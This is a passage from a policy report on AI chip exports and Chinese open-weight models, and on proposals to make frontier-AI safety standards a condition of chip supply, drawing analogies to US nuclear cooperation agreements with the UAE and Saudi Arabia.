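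Huawei made a more concrete bid in Egypt, offering the government 1,408 chips from its newest series for training models and 600 more, possibly of an older type, for running them. Al-Eqtisadiah's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* reports that the data centers were for military, surveillance and other government uses. The offer amounted to about one in every 750 chips that Huawei will make this year. Stan says the chips together would have had roughly the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors.

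The US State Department tried to put together a bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to rival Huawei's for a project in Egypt before China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo on September 1. Soon after Xi left, Egypt announced a $1 billion data center that will use Nvidia technology. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, gives its size as 200 megawatts, but Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, reports that it will start with only 20. It isn't clear whether this data center replaced the project Huawei had bid for.

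Malaysia was considering an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C. If it buys the chip, it will be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). But in 2025 the United States warned that using the 910C anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. Washington can therefore threaten client states that buy Chinese chips, much as it threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. No government has yet openly defied the warning.

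Customers who rent computing power don't need to import chips. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei began offering foreign customers clusters of its newest chips on November 30, 2026. Huawei already had cloud data centers in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Egypt, but the new chips may still be in China, because foreign customers can rent machines there over the internet. Either way, the service gives China the same kind of power over foreign customers that the United States has through American clouds.

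### What an open-weight model can replace

Chinese developers have had far more success abroad with models than with hardware. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most, so this doesn't show what governments or large companies use. But Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2 Think both build on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models.

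The day after the US order against Anthropic's models in June, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it promoted as available across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this as a response to the order. But Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the order probably changed its marketing more than its product. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order will drive European and Asian customers to China because they have no other alternative. His argument is more convincing for models than for chips, which China can't yet supply in large numbers.

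The best open-weight models are still behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes compared Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 with leading American models on hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Chrome's code engine that the model exploited to run its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
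| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so ordinary customers would have gotten less help from those models. The tests also covered only hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski think Kimi K3 is much closer to the frontier as a general-purpose model and a country could use it as a capable fallback. Developers of both kinds of model have made progress since July, so the gap may have changed.

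A free model still needs chips to run on. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up half a byte, which is possible with compression, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes. Huawei's 950DT holds 144 gigabytes, so Corvania, the invented country from earlier, would need at least ten of them for a single copy:

1,400 ÷ 144 ≈ 9.7

At $20,000 per chip, the ten chips needed to run one copy of the model would cost $200,000. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50,000 civil servants use the model at the same time and each copy can serve 100 of them. Corvania would then need 500 copies on 5,000 chips, which would cost $100 million. That is two and a half times as many chips as Huawei offered Egypt, but the cost is far lower than that of competing at the frontier, and Corvania could reduce it by using smaller models for simple work.

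No supplier can switch off a model that Corvania has already downloaded, but China could stop its developers from releasing new ones. The United States could also try to restrict Chinese models. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering this, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a joint statement defending open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries keep their own copies of models they have lawfully obtained, along with the chips to run them.

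### Do Chinese models come with conditions?

China has strict rules for AI at home. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. More than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The 2023 rules on generative AI, which include the requirement to uphold "core socialist values", don't apply to services offered only abroad.

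China's official proposals leave other countries more freedom. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called on suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries that use their AI, supported risk-based testing, and said that AI should stay under human control. In July 2025 it published an action plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. These are political statements, and they don't require a country to adopt any AI law before buying Chinese technology. That may appeal to governments that resent American conditions, but it also gives Chinese suppliers a reason not to ask what buyers do with their products.

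Chinese open-weight models can still carry China's political limits abroad. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The center isn't neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports. Perplexity, an American AI search company, provides better evidence. In February 2025 it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about subjects that China censors, because the downloaded model often avoided them. This shows that the limits can persist outside China, but that a skilled user can remove many of them. A government that builds a national model on Chinese weights without checking for these limits may spread them by accident.

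### Who buys surveillance AI from China?

Exported technology could also change how states govern even if the exporter sets no formal conditions. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, studied this using data on international deals for surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021. They started with the sources behind a 2019 report on AI surveillance, searched company websites and news reports for more deals, and had research assistants check the deals. They found 1,636 deals, with China as the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215.

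The table gives the average number of deals per country among the 100 largest economies. "Weak democracies" are countries with low scores on Polity, a standard measure of how democratic a government is.

| Buyer | Deals with China | Deals with the US | Deals with all exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

Autocracies may buy more from China in general, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. After this adjustment, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such clear pattern.

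Beraja and colleagues then used a global database of news events to measure political unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years with more unrest, and imports didn't rise before the unrest began. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did China's exports of other advanced technologies. Election fairness and other measures of democracy also declined in the countries that bought this technology during unrest.

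This is good evidence that governments under pressure turn to China for surveillance technology, but much weaker evidence that the technology changes how they govern. A government that wants to suppress protests might buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year, and it could have harassed the opposition without the cameras. The study also does not show that China asked any buyer to become more repressive. The buyers seem to have wanted more control already.

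The data come largely from public announcements, so they miss secret deals, and they include prices for only about 5 percent of deals. American companies might avoid publicizing sales to autocracies, but when Beraja and colleagues left American exports out of their comparisons between China and other countries, the results were very similar.

More recent Chinese deals in the Gulf look similar. Lee, writing for the US-funded outlet Alhurra, reports that much of China's AI business in Saudi Arabia and the UAE involves surveillance and smart cities rather than computing power for frontier models. The largest contract with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company.

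### What competition does to safety standards

A second supplier helps clients refuse both good and bad demands. In the earlier example, Corvania stood to lose $5 billion without American chips. A testing law would cost it $100 million, and dropping its own law would cost it $600 million.

Suppose better Chinese supply reduces the loss to $500 million. Corvania will now pass the testing law only if it thinks the threat is at least 20 percent likely to be carried out, up from 2 percent. No threat will make it drop its own law, because losing the full $500 million would cost less than giving in. Competition therefore protects clients first from the demands that are most expensive to meet. Some of those demands would be harmful, but a demand to create a regulator with real power over AI developers might also be expensive.

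Competition could also lead suppliers to loosen their terms. When Huawei pursued contracts in Egypt and Malaysia, the United States responded by improving its own offers. Public accounts of these offers don't mention model testing. But the omission doesn't show that Washington dropped safety standards because of Huawei, since American deals in the Gulf also lacked them, and Huawei had few chips to sell there.

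A supplier with a much better product can still set conditions. G42 removed its Huawei equipment because it wanted American chips, even though that meant accepting American monitoring. If Chinese chips catch up, the United States will find it harder to impose terms, whether to protect its technology or to make AI safer. They probably won't catch up soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

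Open-weight models are a more immediate problem for safety standards. In the July tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and users can remove those safeguards with further training. When Anthropic learned of a weakness in Fable 5, it could add a stricter classifier for every user at once. Moonshot can improve its next model but can't fix the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. A client state could require its own hospitals and ministries to run the model behind filters, but this wouldn't stop a criminal in another country from running the same weights unfiltered.

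## Proposals to make safety standards a condition of supply

No published chip agreement requires a client to test its AI models for dangerous abilities. Two proposals from 2024 would do so by letting countries import the most advanced chips only if they regulate the most powerful models. Both borrow from nuclear policy, where the United States has already set conditions on supply. In 2009, it got the United Arab Emirates to give up uranium enrichment in return for nuclear cooperation.

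### Two designs from 2024

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposes a club of states led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise gain little, and keep chips and cloud computing from outsiders who might undercut them. The shared benefits would help make up for the money and perhaps business that regulation costs a country. Without limits on chips, a developer could escape the rules by moving to a country outside the club.

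O'Keefe's safety standard covers only catastrophic risks. Developers would test each model for specific dangerous capabilities before deploying it. Each country could regulate models without those capabilities as it liked, while common rules would govern whether and how developers could release the others. He leaves the details open, partly because researchers don't yet know how to reliably control AI systems whose behavior is too complicated for people to evaluate.

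*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would restrict chip exports to countries that don't follow the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to countries that don't follow the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries that might attract developers with lax rules as tax havens attract companies with low taxes. Countries that regulate AI would have good reasons not to sell chips to a haven, because they would lose business to it and a dangerous model trained there could still harm them.

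| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Member states negotiate it, then write it into their own laws | The International AI Agency, building on AI summits and national testing institutes |
| Who checks it | The club's own experts and other members; powerful members also use intelligence and diplomacy | The agency, through documents and remote monitoring at first and perhaps inspections later |
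| What compliance earns | Frontier chips and models, plus help such as subsidized model access, computing capacity or cash | Permission to import large numbers of the most advanced chips |
| What a breach costs | Expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software | No more of these chips until the country complies |

Belfield's agreement needs the active support of only a few places, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also leave most of the chip trade alone, since he estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is advanced enough to matter. O'Keefe's proposal offers clients more, but he acknowledges that a country could collect its share of chips or model weights and then leave the club. Access to a model on someone else's servers would be a safer benefit to offer, because the supplier could withdraw it.

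Belfield would introduce his agreement in four phases. Chipmakers and large buyers would first record every advanced chip in a registry. Suppliers would then keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, with random audits, and later build security features into the chips. Countries would not have to meet safety standards to keep importing chips until the last phase. The earlier phases impose only security conditions, so a supplier could complete them and gain much more control over its clients without ever requiring safety standards. US policy has so far moved in that direction, from the Diffusion Rule to the Gulf chip agreements.

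### How the UAE gave up enrichment

The UAE wanted nuclear power, and US companies can't export certain nuclear materials and technology to a country that has no cooperation agreement with the United States. The two governments signed one in January 2009 but soon reopened it, mainly to add an explicit ban on enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Both have civilian uses but can also produce material for a bomb. The final version, published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), was the first US nuclear cooperation agreement in which the partner accepted such a ban. It took effect that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

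The UAE gave up little. It had no enrichment plant and had already announced a policy of buying its fuel abroad, which the agreement made legally binding. In return, the United States made nuclear trade possible and promised to try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn* recounts that the UAE went on to build its Barakah power plant with South Korean help.

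Because the UAE promised not to enrich uranium at all, inspectors could check its promise by looking for any enrichment, without having to judge whether it was responsible. The IAEA already had inspectors and methods for this work. The United States would not license any exports under the agreement until the UAE had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities and brought the Additional Protocol into force. The Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and follow up on suspicions about undeclared sites. Inspectors need this access because a country can hide centrifuges in a small building or underground.

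If the UAE seriously violated the agreement, the United States could stop cooperating and demand its equipment and material back, though it would have to pay fair market value for them. If the violation was accidental and fixable, the United States would have to try to give the UAE time to correct it. The United States also promised not to withhold its consent to activities such as enrichment to gain a commercial advantage. A chip supplier could reassure clients with a similar promise not to use a safety rule to win trade disputes.

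Inspectors might be able to check a ban on training models above a certain size as easily as they can check whether a centrifuge exists. But most client states want to train and use AI, so a safety standard has to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, which takes much more judgment.

### Saudi Arabia holds out for better terms

President Obama told Congress that the UAE agreement could become a model for the region. This seemed plausible at the time because Saudi Arabia and Bahrain had agreed in preliminary arrangements in 2008 not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies, according to a 2009 report in Arms Control Today.

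But Saudi Arabia came to want its own fuel industry. Its talks with the United States went on for more than a decade and stalled because it refused to give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the eventual deal. Saudi Arabia also had other potential suppliers and asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two power reactors.

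In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia without either condition. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promotes it as the basis for a multibillion-dollar partnership. The two countries will study uranium enrichment for two years, and if both then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could host enrichment to 5 percent. After another study, the limit could rise to 20 percent, and enriching to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The IAEA will get extra inspection powers, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate.

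If the study doesn't support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could still pursue it after ten years, alone or with another partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026).

President Trump confused matters by publicly stating two conditions that are not in the text sent to Congress. He wrote that "there will be no enrichment of material", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*, and that the agreement depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognized Israel. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement will probably take effect in December 2026, although the next Congress could make it hard to carry out.

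The Saudi deal also affects the UAE, which made sure in 2009 that its terms would be no worse than its neighbors'. If another country in the Middle East gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks about amending its own agreement. It doesn't automatically gain the right to enrich uranium, but it has a good argument that Washington rewarded Saudi Arabia for refusing to give up that right.

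The two cases fit the bargaining condition from earlier in this report. The UAE gave up little by promising not to enrich uranium, so even modest benefits were enough to persuade it. Saudi Arabia valued enrichment much more and could buy reactors from other companies, while the United States wanted the business. A government that makes safety a condition of chip sales would be similarly tempted to drop that condition for an important customer.

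### How a supplier could check

To enforce a safety standard, a supplier would have to find out where developers are training powerful models and whether anyone has tested those models properly. Monitoring the computers helps mainly with the first task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of many methods that policy proposals rely on. A method rated "near-term" still needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

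| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and technical records | How many chips a customer used, which type and for how long | Usable now |
| Software that recognizes AI training | Whether a job is AI training; it reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model | Usable now with cooperative providers |
| Electricity monitoring | Whether a large group of chips is running, but not what it is computing | Usable now for rough detection |
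| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips and who owns that company | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | How much computation each chip has performed | Needs research and development |

Cloud records could tell a regulator which models to test. Suppose a provider in Corvania, the invented country from earlier, reports that one customer used 20,000 H100 chips for 60 days. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, the total is:

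20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ operations

If records of rented computing power showed that a customer had used four times the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, a client state's regulator could ask the customer what it had trained and send evaluators to test the model. The records can't replace those tests, because a safe model and a dangerous one can take the same amount of compute to train. They also cover only rented machines, so the regulator would need separate reports from companies that own their chips.

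Inspections can use existing technology but need the host country's permission. Belfield would limit them to the largest data centers and have inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks, so that companies could protect their trade secrets. He warns that negotiating inspections could take a long time, since the IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to agree on an inspection model. G42's acceptance of American monitoring suggests that a client will agree to intrusive checks if it wants chips badly enough. But inspectors checking compliance with a safety standard would also need access to the models.

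A chip can help prove where it is by answering a coded message from a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the answer takes limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Abu Dhabi gets an answer within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away (300,000 km per second × 0.002 seconds ÷ 2) and so can't be in China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in, and that customers could choose to install it.

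In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, the best-known US bill on chip tracking. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export, starting within six months of the bill becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user. These are security conditions, since regulators can't determine from a chip's location what safeguards are on the model it runs.

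Chips that measure their own workload would be more useful for safety, but they are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the necessary features, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then, clients may have better alternatives to American chips, and the supplier may no longer be able to insist that they use chips with these features.

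Belfield also discusses chips that would slow down or stop without regular approval from an outside authority. Such chips could make a safety standard easier to enforce, but the supplier could use the same control in a dispute over digital taxes. He describes another design that would require several parties to approve a large training run before it could begin. If the client and other countries were among those parties, the supplier couldn't authorize a run alone, but it could still block one.

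### Is compute still a good measure of danger?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), the model that took Corvania's customer 4 × 10²⁵ operations would take only 5 × 10²⁴ after three years, half the EU's threshold. Its training run would no longer stand out in the cloud records, although the model would be just as dangerous. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers made large gains in efficiency or if more compute stopped producing better models.

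O'Keefe defends compute thresholds because regulators can measure compute before or during training, but often learn what a model can do only after its developer has finished it. He also avoids part of the problem by using compute to identify developers and capability tests to decide which rules apply to their models. New dangers may still appear first in the largest models, and a supplier that monitors those models would give others some time to prepare. But the efficiency objection is convincing against any plan to permanently keep a dangerous capability from a country by limiting its chips.

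### Whose rules are they?

Critics have long faulted the NPT for allowing some states to have nuclear weapons while barring others. Belfield expects the same complaint about his proposed agreement, and thinks the UAE and Saudi Arabia in particular could resent limits on their chips. O'Keefe wants the countries that would receive benefits to help design the whole package from the beginning. He also thinks allies may want formal procedures to restrain the most powerful members.

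Shared control would make the rules fairer and might also make them last longer. The United States could drop its nuclear conditions for Saudi Arabia because the 2009 model was American policy, not a binding rule for all suppliers. If the Netherlands, Japan and other chip-supplying countries had to approve an exception, a president would find it harder to trade away a safety standard for investment or military help. But for the same reason, Washington may not want to share control.

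### Will clients go elsewhere?

A condition that clients dislike gives them a reason to build their own chips or buy Chinese ones. Belfield replies that current export controls already give them this reason, and that today's chip supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Chips also go out of date too quickly for a client to stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. Huawei's small output supports his argument for the next few years. O'Keefe acknowledges that his plan would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside the club.

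Rival suppliers can agree on a minimum standard. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members include the United States, Russia and China, has said since 2011 that countries should have the Additional Protocol or an accepted substitute before they receive enrichment technology. The guideline isn't binding, but the Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with this technology. The United States, however, signed a deal that opens the way to such a transfer without the Additional Protocol. A similar agreement on chips would eventually have to include China, but Belfield thinks his proposed agency is more likely to start without it.

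### The missing American standard

Both proposals date from 2024, when the Biden administration's executive order on sharing safety test results was still in force. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The United States could hardly ask Saudi Arabia to impose requirements on developers that American developers don't face, and O'Keefe's plan depends on members regulating their own companies first.

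American advice on the Gulf hasn't filled this gap either. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended "security measures and safeguards" for data centers there, but these were meant to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. The United States could borrow a standard, such as the EU's code of practice, but it would have to drop its opposition to that code before asking clients to follow it.

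The 2026 debate about pacing AI development could produce an American standard. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require frontier developers to undergo risk assessments and outside testing and to accept evaluators inside their companies. It would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

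Amodei's rules would apply to developers, so they wouldn't on their own require anything of a client state. An American company that trained a model in Abu Dhabi would remain subject to American law, so the rules could still cover it. But they might not cover a foreign developer that used imported chips, such as G42 or Humain. To reach those developers, the United States could make future chip shipments depend on the host country reporting large training runs, admitting evaluators, enforcing the waiting period, and stopping any run the evaluators judged too dangerous. A country that refused could become the kind of compute haven Belfield worries about.

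Most client states could accept these terms today with little sacrifice because they have no frontier developer to slow down. The UAE made a similar concession in 2009, when it agreed to forgo uranium enrichment before it had built an enrichment industry. Accepting the terms will become harder as clients gain computing power and train better models. Once G42 has built its planned 5-gigawatt campus, for example, the UAE would have much more to lose by letting foreign evaluators stop a training run.
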